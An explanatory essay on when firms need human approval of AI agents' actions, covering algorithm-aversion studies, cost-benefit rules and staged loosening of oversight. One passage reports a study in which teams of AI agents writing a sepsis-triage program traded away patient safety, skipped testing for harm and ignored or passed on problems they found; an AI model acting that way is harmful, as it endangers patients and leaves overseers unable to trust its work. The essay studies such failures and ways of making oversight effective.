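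Later studies have found the same effect, though not always as strongly. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 people in Germany, mostly young professionals and graduate students, to imagine choosing employees for promotion or dismissal. About 30% of those who had not seen the algorithm work let it decide, compared with about 15% of those who had watched it over ten trial rounds. The effect was roughly a third as large as in the original experiments. Avoiding the algorithm was also less clearly a mistake, since it was only about as accurate as the participants.

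Not everyone starts out distrusting algorithms. In an experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), participants preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate person 66% of the time. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* found roughly as many people who favoured algorithms as avoided them. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a summary of an analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. If so, managers should be more comfortable with an agent that refunds fees than with one that decides on payment relief. A manager who resists both equally may be reacting to something other than the agent's ability or the customer's need for personal treatment.

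Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with respondents from West Point, the US Military Academy. Both groups failed to follow correct advice from an algorithm about 45% of the time. That measure is crude because it counts everyone who didn't take the advice, whatever their reason.

Distrust can also fade. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, found that people initially favoured an algorithmic adviser over a human one. A single error sharply reduced their trust, but an explanation of the error restored it, sometimes to above the starting level. Trust fell and recovered more sharply among participants who knew more about finance. An honest account of what went wrong may therefore help a nervous department more than a new approval step, and it costs much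 less.

One reason for the steep fall may be that people assume algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from their mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that this assumption partly explains why consumers avoid algorithmic advice. It is a poor reason to reject an agent, because a firm can correct the agent's instructions. A manager has a much better reason if the same error returns after two attempts to fix it.

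### Keeping the final say

People accept software more readily if they can change its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals, based on a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. When participants could use a model's predictions only unchanged or not at all, 51% used the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 74% did. Showing them how the model worked made no significant difference.

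| What participants could do with the model's predictions | Average error (bikes) |
|---|---|
| Accept them unchanged or not use the model | 128 |
| Adjust them by up to 50, or not use the model | 110 |
| Change them freely | 100 |

The model's own average error was about 80, so most participants would have done better not to adjust its predictions. The freedom to adjust seems to have helped mainly because more people used the model. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, by contrast, letting people adjust the algorithm's recommendations made it more popular by 7 percentage points but made the final decisions less accurate, partly because people were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were worst.

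A firm may therefore add an approver to win over a sceptical department. This can be worth doing to get a useful agent into service, but the firm should record the approver as a concession to the department. If it records the approver as a safety control, people will be afraid to remove the step even after the department has got used to the agent.

Managers usually defend having the final say by arguing that they have information the software lacks. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) tested this at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could choose whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. They judged hires mainly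 by how long they stayed, because the median worker left after only 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires, which suggests that they weren't making exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people hired stayed for 6–7% less time. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants in this group stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Output data, available for a quarter of the hires, gave no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster work.

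The study was not an experiment, and the researchers couldn't see job offers. Some apparent exceptions may therefore be cases where the green applicant had turned the job down, although the result held when the researchers looked only at pools with many green applicants. They also warn that managers' private knowledge may be more valuable in skilled jobs, and that curbing discretion could demoralise managers or silence those who do know better. The finding doesn't settle whether the lender's staff should be able to overrule its agent on payment relief, where a phone call can reveal facts that no test would contain. But it does weaken the assumption that an override shows insight. The lender could use the same method by taking similar cases and comparing employees who often overrule the agent with colleagues who rarely do.

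### Fear of blame

A manager makes a defensive decision when they believe one option is best for the organisation but choose another because it better protects them personally. For *C. Y. A* (2018), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a public administration, who on average classed 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the previous year as defensive. The true figure may well be higher, because the managers were reporting on themselves. The Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019) attributes the behaviour to a poor error culture and a lack of open communication.

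*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with an experiment in which 315 managers of a large organisation responded to scenarios. Managers made more defensive decisions when they lacked both a leader they found authentic and psychological safety, meaning that people can speak up or admit a mistake without being punished. Having either one offset the lack of the other. The paper estimates that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8% of its annual revenue in forgone opportunities. This is a first estimate for a single organisation, and neither study was about AI agents.

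The same incentive could apply to an agent, though. Suppose the lender's agent proposes 5,000 refunds a month, an employee needs three minutes to approve each one, and staff time costs £25 an hour. Approval then costs £6,250 a month. If 1% of the refunds are wrong by an average of £15, the errors total £750, and an approver who catches 40% of them saves £300. The lender loses nearly £6,000 a month by requiring approval. But the head of refunds won't have to explain £6,000 of ordinary staff costs, while one absurd refund reported in a newspaper might end their career, so requiring approval is the sensible choice for them.

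A firm is liable for what its AI agent does, so a manager can easily present human approval as a legal requirement. An approval log also shifts blame down the hierarchy to the employee who approved a refund.

Maasland and Weißmüller found little evidence that fear of blame also has the opposite effect, leading managers to hand unpleasant decisions to software so that they can blame it afterwards. Participants let the algorithm decide on dismissals in 25% of cases and on promotions in 21%, a difference that could easily be chance. They were only imagining that they were managers and had nobody to answer to, so the experiment may understate how much blame matters to a real manager.

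### Jobs and influence

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's predictions than over their own. The comparison is only suggestive because it draws on separate experiments, but the researchers infer that people may resist an algorithm more if it threatens to replace them. MIT Sloan reports that people welcome AI more readily in countries with low unemployment, which fits the same explanation, although such countries differ from others in many ways.

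Departments also have an interest in keeping oversight work. A head of operations with 30 people approving refunds has a larger budget and more say in the firm than one with three. When the lender wants to know whether the approvals are still necessary, it will ask the people who carry them out, who know the work best but also have the most to lose from the answer. If they say the agent isn't ready, they are giving a technical opinion and also defending their department, and they may not be able to separate the two.

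Protecting jobs can be an ethical aim. An employer owes something to people who have worked there for 20 years, and in a town with few other employers, job cuts harm many people besides the staff who leave. The aim counts as reluctance only when someone presents it as protection for customers. It may justify employing people, but it doesn't by itself justify having them approve refunds. The lender could keep all 30 and have them phone borrowers who have just missed a payment, which would probably help those borrowers far more.

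Arguing openly for their jobs is also safer for staff. If they defend their positions by saying the agent makes too many errors, they lose the argument once it improves enough. An agreement about retraining, redeployment or the pace of change doesn't depend on the agent's error rate. The risk of arguing openly is that the board may refuse.

### The reasons firms give

Firms surveyed about why they hold agents back mostly give respectable reasons. PYMNTS's *Trust Issues Keep Firms Cautious About Agentic AI Rollouts* reports on a June 2025 survey in which 80% of highly automated companies named data security and privacy as their top concern about agents. Integration with existing systems came next at 62%, followed by output accuracy at 57%. In response, many of these companies had employees review and approve the agents' output.

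That response fits only the last of the three concerns. Having an employee approve a finished letter doesn't stop an agent from reading 10,000 customer records it didn't need, or help it work with an old ledger system. Narrower access rights would help with the first problem, and engineers with the second. A firm that answers every concern with the same approval step may be seeking reassurance more than risk control. The survey can't establish this, since few executives would tell a researcher they were afraid of being blamed.

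*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews in March and April 2026 with 18 senior practitioners in industries such as banking, defence, telecoms and aviation about using AI to build software. It proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the authority a firm gives its AI should match the firm's testing, containment and oversight. Too much authority is dangerous, while too little causes "unnecessary friction". The paper doesn't treat more autonomy as better in itself, so a maker of driver-assistance systems and a software consultancy can both be right to stop at different levels.

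### Prudence or reluctance in British finance

Only 2% of the firms that answered the detailed questions in the Bank of England and FCA's survey let agents act with limited real-time human involvement. The firms may be acting prudently. The best agents still failed almost half of the tasks in the banking test described earlier, mistakes with money can hurt people, and firms hold back most on sensitive acts such as payments. Alternatively, senior managers may be protecting themselves because they are personally accountable and unsure what the regulator will accept.

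An institution's overall pattern of caution doesn't show whether it is trying to prevent harm or avoid blame, because the actions that could do the most harm are mostly also the ones that would bring the most blame. The two motives are easier to tell apart when an action carries a high risk of one but not the other. A wrongful refusal of payment relief can ruin a borrower without anyone at the lender hearing about it. A refund paid to someone who wasn't entitled to it does almost no harm but shows up in the accounts. A lender mainly afraid of blame would concentrate its reviewers on the refunds, even though reviewing the refusals would prevent more harm.

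| Data to collect | If firms are prudent | If firms are reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions need approval | Those that harm customers most, including refusals | Those that would embarrass the firm, mainly payments |
| Error rates | Measured for the agent and for staff | Measured for the agent only, or not at all |
| Approvals after the agent improves | Fewer | As many as before |
| Approvals after an incident | More if it revealed a new kind of error | More after any incident with publicity |

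The survey's published results contain none of this. For now, prudence alone is enough to explain why so few firms let agents run complex tasks without supervision. It is a weaker explanation for requiring human approval of small, capped refunds that the firm can easily correct. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that only around half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. A firm that doesn't monitor its agents can't know whether it is being too cautious or too lax.

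### What reluctant staff may know

A manager in a hurry can mistake a well-founded objection for habit. For example, an employee who has handled refunds for 15 years might object to letting the agent pay them over Christmas, but can only say that it always goes wrong then. The reason might be that a payment file arrives late over the bank holidays, so some fees appear twice in the ledger for a few days. Nobody wrote this down because the staff always waited until January. The agent would refund both entries.

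Old processes are full of such knowledge, and a worry isn't baseless just because someone can't justify it. The experiment by Bohlen and colleagues gives some support for taking such worries seriously. Of its 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those could see its predictions. Some will have been lucky, but the researchers think that access to the model's output let people spot and correct its weaknesses.

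The lender can test whether its objectors can tell which refunds are likely to be wrong. It could ask them to mark which of the next 300 refunds they would stop, then have an expert who hasn't seen the marks check all 300. If 15% of the marked refunds are wrong and only 2% of the unmarked ones are, the objectors have noticed a real pattern, even if they can't describe it. The lender can then look at what the marked cases have in common and either change the agent's instructions or send such cases to a person. If the two rates are about the same, the lender has learned, from a test the objectors helped to design, that their marks don't help identify wrong refunds.

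### Cutting staff and calling it efficiency

Firms can make the opposite mistake of removing people to save money and describing the result as better service. Saving money is a legitimate aim, and lower costs can benefit customers, but firms go wrong when they treat the saving as evidence of quality. A firm can test itself much as it would test a reluctant manager, by asking whether it would still consider the agent good enough if using it saved nothing. Pressure in this direction seems common. Of the 15 professionals whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed, 13 described a rush to implement AI without proper attention to the risks, far more than were confused about the AI Act.

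Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known example. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. It had looked at service quality as well as cost, and said that customers were as satisfied as they were with human staff and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

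In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again, so that customers could always speak to a person. He conceded that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising the work, and that this had lowered quality. Opponents of AI in customer service have quoted him ever since, but Klarna kept its AI assistant. In November 2025 it estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time staff, more than before the return to hiring. Klarna's mistake was making it too hard for customers to reach a person when the assistant couldn't help. An average satisfaction score can hide that problem if most enquiries are simple.

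The Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a different error when it announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. It took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It admitted that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. The employees could keep their roles, move to another part of the bank or leave.

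The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week should have raised doubts, because spread over 45 people it is about 44 calls each, or nine a day. Even if these staff did nothing but answer such calls, each call would have needed to take around 50 minutes for the bot to replace them all. The bank had misjudged how much work was left for people, but nothing in the episode shows that the bot gave customers wrong answers. The union had an obvious interest in saving the jobs, and it was also right about the workload.

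## Deciding where a human is needed and for how long

A manager who won't give up an approval step and a bank that cuts staff too early have usually both failed to establish what the person in the process contributes. If an agent has several tasks, the firm has to establish this separately for each action, because it can infer very little about refusing payment relief from the answer for a £12 refund.

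British regulators already distinguish between kinds of action. Albu reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions at speed and scale. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), first published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from supervision and from schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator. It covers three areas, which the law firm Latham & Watkins lists in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The firm advises companies to compare each of their uses of AI with the FCA's examples and to be ready to show how they meet its expectations. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone likewise argues in Actuarial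 Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* that insurers will need separate controls for different uses.

A list of uses may still be too coarse. The lender could enter "customer service agent" as a single use and choose one form of oversight for answers, refunds and payment relief.

### Six steps for each action

An action, for this purpose, is anything the agent does that changes a customer's position, and refusing counts. The lender's agent can pay a refund or decline it, grant relief or refuse it, and tell a borrower that a charge is correct. The lender can take each of these through six steps:

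1. **Name the duty, ethical reason or harm.** "Compliance" and "safety" are too vague. "Borrowers who qualify for relief are refused and then default" is specific enough to measure.
2. **Check the source.** If somebody cites a law, find the provision and read which actions it covers. If somebody cites a harm, look for it in test results, complaints and past cases.
3. **Ask whether a person would reduce it.** This depends on what the reviewer can see, how much time they have and how many errors they catch when somebody tests them.
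4. **Compare the alternatives.** Software limits, delays, ways to undo an action and automated checks may do the same job for less.
5. **Choose the form of oversight that fits the ground.**
6. **Write down what evidence would end or loosen it,** and who will judge that evidence.

If the law requires a person, the lender must provide one, however the costs compare. The lender can still use the other steps to make that person effective and to avoid requiring one for actions the law doesn't cover.

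It is hard to judge from ordinary records whether a person would reduce the harm. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI's recommendation. Phiri asks whether the organisation could show six months later what the clinician saw, which version of the model made the recommendation and whether anyone could still have intervened. Royce Priem replied that a firm must record some of these facts when the decision is made, because nobody can reconstruct them later. For the lender, one such fact is whether the money had already left when the employee pressed "reject".

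The alternatives to a reviewer work in different ways:

- A spending limit caps the loss, as the lender's £50 limit on each refund does.
- A delay gives somebody else time to object. The agent could tell a borrower that it intends to refuse relief, list the facts it relied on and wait seven days for corrections.
- Undoing an action limits how long the harm lasts. The lender could reverse a wrongly charged late fee, along with any interest on it, as soon as the error came to light.
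- An automated check compares the action with a record, for example by confirming that the fee exists in the ledger and that nobody has refunded it already.

A delay is useless if nobody reads the notice, and an automated check finds only the errors its designers thought of. But a human approver would find it very hard to compete with a check that costs a penny and stops half the incorrect refunds.

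The last choice is the form of oversight, and the ground usually narrows it down:

| Ground | Form that usually fits |
|---|---|
| The law reserves the decision for a person | Prior approval by someone who really decides |
| The law gives customers a review on request | Human appeal |
| Severe, lasting harm that depends on individual circumstances | Prior approval |
| One fault that could affect many customers | Sample review, with the power to stop the agent |
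| A loss that builds up slowly enough for a person to interrupt | Live monitoring |
| Somebody should answer for the decisions | A named manager who reads a sample |

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, follows a similar order. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance, and define checkpoints where a person must approve, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. This order makes sense because a good limit can make a checkpoint unnecessary. The framework is voluntary, and a lender that follows it still has to decide which actions are high-stakes enough to need a checkpoint.

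### When prior approval is worth its cost

That decision comes down to comparing the average loss per action with and without a reviewer. Six quantities matter:

- p, the share of the agent's actions that are wrong;
- d, the catch rate;
- L, the loss from an error that nobody corrects;
- c, the cost of one review, including the customer's wait;
- f, the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly changes;
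- M, the loss from one such wrongful override.

Without a reviewer, the average loss is p·L. With one, the errors that slip through cost p·(1 − d)·L, wrongful overrides cost (1 − p)·f·M, and the review itself costs c. Prior approval therefore pays when

p·L > p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·M + c

Subtracting the loss from missed errors, p·(1 − d)·L, from both sides leaves a simpler rule:

**p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M**

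The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the staff time, delay and new mistakes that the review creates for the lender and its customers.

L has to include the customer's loss as well as the lender's, because few wrongly refused borrowers bring a claim. It should exclude any loss that a later appeal or refund would repair. The error rate, p, should be the rate with the limits and automated checks already running. Otherwise, the reviewer will get credit for catching errors that software would have stopped anyway.

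If one review costs more than p·L, approval costs more than it saves even with a perfect reviewer, so the lender doesn't need to measure the catch rate. Under the rule, approval also becomes harder to justify as an agent improves, because each review costs about the same while there are fewer errors to catch.

Reviewers may catch most of the small errors but miss the worst ones. In that case, p·d·L calculated with an average catch rate overstates what they save, and the lender should calculate it separately for minor and serious errors.

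### The lender's figures

All the figures here are invented. A real lender would estimate the error rate from past cases, and the catch rate and wrongful overrides from tests of its reviewers. Reviewing an answer or a refund costs £2, which covers three minutes of staff time at £25 an hour and 75p for the customer's wait. Reviewing a refusal of relief takes half an hour, including a phone call to the borrower, and costs £15, including the wait.

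| | Answers about charges | Refunds up to £50 | Refusals of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Catch rate (d) | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Loss per uncaught error (L) | £20 | £50 | £2,000 |
| Cost of one review (c) | £2 | £2 | £15 |
| Wrongful override rate (f) | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Loss per wrongful override (M) | £5 | £5 | £200 |
| **Loss prevented per review** | **£0.10** | **£0.60** | **£60** |
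| **Total cost per review** | **£2.05** | **£2.05** | **£24.50** |

Approving each answer about charges would cost about 20 times what it saves. Reviewing a sample works much better if the errors come from a recurring fault. Suppose the agent answers 500 questions a day and a mistake in the fee schedule makes 2% of the answers wrong. A reviewer who reads 20 answers a day and recognises half the errors will find the first one after five days on average. By then about 50 borrowers will have had a wrong answer, at a total loss of £1,000, some of which the lender can repay. At the same £2 per answer, the five days of sampling cost £200. Approving every answer over those five days would cost £5,000, and the reviewer would still miss half the errors.

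**Refunds.** Even a reviewer who caught every wrong refund would save only £1 for each £2.05 spent. At the assumed catch rate of 60%, the agent would have to get nearly 7% of refunds wrong before approval saved more than it cost. If the lender raised the £50 cap, approval would save more than it cost for refunds above about £171, assuming that reviewers performed equally well and that a wrong refund lost the full amount. The lender could therefore let the agent pay small refunds alone and send only the larger ones to an employee.

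For refusals of relief, approval prevents more than twice as much loss as it costs. It would still be worth its cost if a wrongful refusal cost the borrower less than the estimated £2,000, as long as the figure was above about £817. The reviewer would also still be needed with a seven-day delay, because even if borrowers' corrections cut the error rate to 3%, approval would save £36 for a cost of £24.70.

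Whether approval is worth its cost depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. With these figures, each refusal carries an average loss of £100, so approval costs more than it saves if reviewers catch fewer than 24.5% of the errors. A lender whose reviewers caught only 20% would spend £24.50 per refusal to save £20, and could reasonably replace approval with something better, such as the delay or a stronger appeal.

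The lender is not allowed to do that where the law requires the review, as it usually does when the agent relies on health information without explicit consent. The lender must then improve a review that has a low catch rate, for instance by assigning more experienced staff or allowing more time. If spending £20 on each review instead of £15 raised the catch rate from 20% to 40%, the review would save £40 for a total cost of £29.50.

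The calculation should compare only lawful arrangements. If a lender put a price on a legal duty, such as the expected fine, it could conclude that breaking the law was cheaper.

### Costs that build up slowly

The sum treats each action separately, so it misses damage that appears only after years of automation. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a way for firms to account for it. The three researchers work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, and their protocol assesses whole job roles. It scores four risks from 0 to 1, where a high score means more risk. A role has to pass five gates in order, followed by a check on the weighted average of the four scores:

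| Gate | The role fails if | What the firm then does |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation brings a net benefit below 15% | Keeps the human role |
| Loss of unwritten knowledge | The score is 0.70 or more | Keeps the human role |
| Loss of resilience | The score is 0.70 or more | Keeps the human role |
| Regulatory exposure | The score is 0.70 or more | Lets AI act under human supervision |
| Loss of trust | The score is 0.70 or more | Lets AI assist while a human decides |
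| Weighted average | The average is 0.60 or more | Lets AI act under human supervision |

In their examples, entering invoices passes every gate. Sorting technical incidents fails on resilience, with a score of 0.82, partly because people can notice new threats and take over when automated systems fail together. Senior reviews of system design fail on unwritten knowledge, with a score of 0.80. A British loan-approval role scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure, so the AI could do the work under supervision.

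The protocol has two weaknesses as a test of where a person is legitimately needed. First, a legal requirement for human oversight is only one input to the regulatory score, so a role with such a requirement could still pass that gate if little else about it looked sensitive. Second, the trust score rises with the number of employees in the role and the expected effect on team morale, which makes it harder to see whether keeping a person benefits customers or employees. Other things equal, a lender with 30 people approving refunds would have a stronger case for keeping them than one with three, although its customers would be no safer.

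The numbers are also provisional. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set the weights by consensus within the lab and stress that the weights are not official Santander policy. A study is comparing the protocol's recommendations with the outcomes of past automation decisions but has no results yet. Nobody has measured whether two analysts would give the same role the same scores. The researchers warn that a firm could adjust the settings to justify a cost-cutting decision it had already made.

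The concern about lost knowledge is still valid, and the lender can act on it without the scoring. It could send a random 5% of refund requests to employees who handle them without the agent. Those employees would keep their skills and could take over if the agent failed. Because the requests are chosen at random, the lender could also compare the employees' error rate with the agent's on the same kind of work.

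The protocol also warns the firm when automated steps account for at least 80% of a process's working time and none of the remaining steps has a human required by a regulator. Suppose a borrower's case takes five minutes for the question, three for the refund and twenty for the relief decision. Automating the first two steps would bring the automated share to 29%, and automating all three would bring it to 100%. The exception for legally required humans seems too generous, because even a token reviewer would prevent the warning.

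### Responsibility for the whole task

Another risk of deciding action by action is that nobody looks at the result as a whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in teams made up entirely of AI agents. In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine had to write a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

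The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating only the 27 out of 100 patients needed to meet the first goal brought the average to $1,445.

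Teams gave up far more of it than single agents did. With Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 35 percentage points lower for teams. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, it was 59 points lower. Two less capable models showed gaps of only about one and five points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for harmful results, and more likely to ignore a problem they found or treat it as somebody else's.

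Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible. Making one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked on three of the five models but unevenly on the other two. Only combining a safety lead with written safety requirements reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

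The safety lead in these experiments was an AI agent, so the results don't show that a human in that role would do as well. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Anthropic's models, on two programming tasks and ten consulting proposals. But the finding is relevant to a lender that splits payment relief among several agents, with one reading the bank statements, another applying the criteria and a third writing to the borrower. An employee who approves the letter would see only the third agent's work. The lender should write down what the whole process must not do, such as refuse a borrower because a document is missing, and put one agent in charge of checking the complete case.

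### How many correct cases are enough

To loosen oversight, the lender needs evidence that the agent makes few enough errors. Suppose it wants to know whether fewer than 1% of the agent's answers are wrong. If exactly 1% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 299 random answers would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. This is the smallest sample for which the chance is below 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample less likely. So if an expert checks 299 random answers and finds nothing wrong, the lender can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

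"95% confident" here means that an agent with an error rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most one time in 20. The test doesn't establish a 95% probability that this particular agent's error rate is below 1%.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The cases are a random selection of the work the agent will go on doing. Cases that the agent's own developers picked won't do.
- The errors are independent. If 100 of the 299 answers concern the same fee, they amount to much less evidence than 100 different questions.
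- The expert recognises every error. If experts caught only 60% of them, the lender would need 498 clean cases.
- The model, its instructions and the mix of customers stay the same afterwards.
- The lender fixes the size of the sample in advance. A manager who restarts the count after each error will eventually get a clean run from a mediocre agent.

Requiring a sample with no errors can also reject many good agents. An agent that is wrong only 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has just a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. A lender that wants a fairer test can check more cases and allow some errors. At the same level of confidence, it can accept one error in 473 cases or two in 628. It has to choose the sample size and the number of errors allowed before it starts.

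Vulnerable customers need a separate sample. If they make up a tenth of the lender's borrowers, a random sample of 299 will include about 30 of them. Thirty correct decisions only rule out an error rate above about 9.5% for that group. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes with other borrowers but gets one in 20 decisions wrong for vulnerable ones. Its overall error rate would be 0.5%, so a random sample of 299 would have a 22% chance of containing no errors. To have the same confidence for both groups, the lender needs 299 random cases from each.

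The lender's records may not include all of those cases, because they identify only borrowers who have told it about an illness, a bereavement or a money problem. Those borrowers may be the ones who explain themselves best. A reviewer could look for others by reading messages for signs of trouble that the borrower hasn't stated. This would be a separate check, because a sample chosen for such signs is not random.

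### Loosening oversight in stages

Utah provides a clear example of human oversight that decreases on a schedule. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on a physician checks a weekly sample. At every stage, the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a wrong choice.

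The company's permission also expires twelve months after launch, under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The agreement relieves the company of certain rules without endorsing its AI, and patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under the laws it leaves in place.

An earlier pilot in Utah lets Doctronic's AI agent renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the agent may renew that class on its own, and physicians then check a random sample of about 10%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes different stages, in which physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and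 the next 1,000 afterwards. Counting each class separately would help for the same reason as sampling vulnerable customers separately, because an agent that safely renews blood pressure tablets may still make mistakes with antidepressants.

When Utah's medical board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, the state replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer to a fear of immediate harm, but it doesn't address the later stages, for which the state needs evidence from the first stage.

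The number of patients limits how strong that evidence can be. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients' prescriptions, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%. With 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 10,000 would still have a 95% chance of not appearing among the first 500. If physicians had to correct 20 of the first 100 prescriptions, reaching the hundredth patient would not justify reducing oversight. A firm that copies Utah's schedule should therefore set a maximum number of errors for each stage as well as the number of cases.

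The lender could adopt this plan:

| Action | Oversight at launch | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about charges | An expert reads 20 a day | Error rate shown to be below 1%, for vulnerable borrowers too: a smaller sample |
| Paying or declining refunds up to £50 | Automated checks, a daily limit, a sample of payments and refusals, and appeal to a person | The same test: a smaller sample, with the appeal kept |
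| Refusing relief | An employee phones the borrower and approves or rejects the refusal; another employee hears appeals | Error rate shown to be below 2% in both groups: approval only for unusual cases, with the appeal kept |
| Deciding on relief using health information without explicit consent | An employee decides | Explicit consent or a change in the law |

The 2% in the third row comes from the cost rule. With the lender's other figures unchanged, having a person approve refusals costs more than it saves once the agent gets fewer than about 2.1% of them wrong. A sample of 149 refusals with no errors would be enough to show an error rate below 2%. The expert should check what the agent proposed before any reviewer changed it, because otherwise the test would measure the agent and the reviewer together. The lender would still send unusual cases to an employee, because an average error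 rate doesn't show whether each person is treated justly.

Each arrangement also needs a date for reviewing the evidence. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues suggest every quarter for automated roles and every year for roles a firm has decided to keep human, so that neither choice becomes permanent just because nobody revisits it. They also project how the scores will change. If a role scores 0.62 for regulatory exposure today and they expect the score to rise by 0.05 a year, it would reach 0.77 in three years and fail the gate. The firm could automate the role now on condition that it decides again by then. The yearly increase is a guess, but a firm that expects a stricter law can plan for the staff it will need.

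If nobody produces evidence by that date, whether the human check continues should depend on the harm that ending it could cause. If the lender added an approval step for small refunds to reassure a nervous department, the step should lapse unless someone shows that it prevents enough loss. Human approval of relief refusals should continue until someone shows that it is safe to stop, since ending it too early could push borrowers into default. Neither the head of the department that employs the reviewers nor the executive with a target for cutting their cost should make the decision alone.

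The lender also needs to decide in advance when to bring a person back. A new model, a new tool, a major change to the agent's instructions or a move into lending to a different kind of customer makes the old sample unreliable, so the lender should rerun its tests and return to the earlier stage until it has the results. A single error justifies going back only if the tests never produced that kind of error, and the lender should then suspend the tool involved while it finds out why.
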